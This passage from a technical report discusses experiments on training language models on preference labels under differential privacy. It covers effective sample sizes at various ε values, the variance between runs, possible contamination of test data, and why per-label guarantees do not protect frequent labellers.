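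Cho and Sun's results suggest something similar for central privacy. The formula used earlier for 2,048 features gives their 32,000 records an effective size of about 8,100 at ε = 0.5 and 27,000 at ε = 2, but accuracy rose by less than one point. They attribute the small gain to the frozen model, whose features limit what a single layer can learn no matter how little noise is added.

These estimates are rough for several reasons. Jiang and colleagues mostly ran each setting once, and they report that accuracy varies by about one point between runs, nearly as much as the average loss at ε = 1. The ratio of the two losses ranges from 1.6 to 16 across combinations of model and dataset. The first stage of training also differed, since the non-private models imitated only the preferred responses, while the private models had to imitate both responses equally to avoid revealing the label. None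 of these experiments included a direct test, which would compare a model trained on a random 6% of the raw labels with the same model trained on all the labels at ε = 0.5.

Because of the data they use, these experiments may understate how much privacy would reduce performance for a developer with new preferences to learn. Most of the studies use Anthropic's comparisons, which have been public since 2022. Jiang and colleagues could not rule out that earlier training of the Qwen and Llama models had included some of the test datasets. A model that has already learned which responses people like needs few labels to reproduce those preferences, but it may need many more to learn an unfamiliar or contested one.

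In these comparisons of randomised labels, every ε covers a single label. The experiments therefore show that a language model can be trained with label privacy at an acceptable loss in performance, but they do not test a comparable guarantee for a person who labels regularly.
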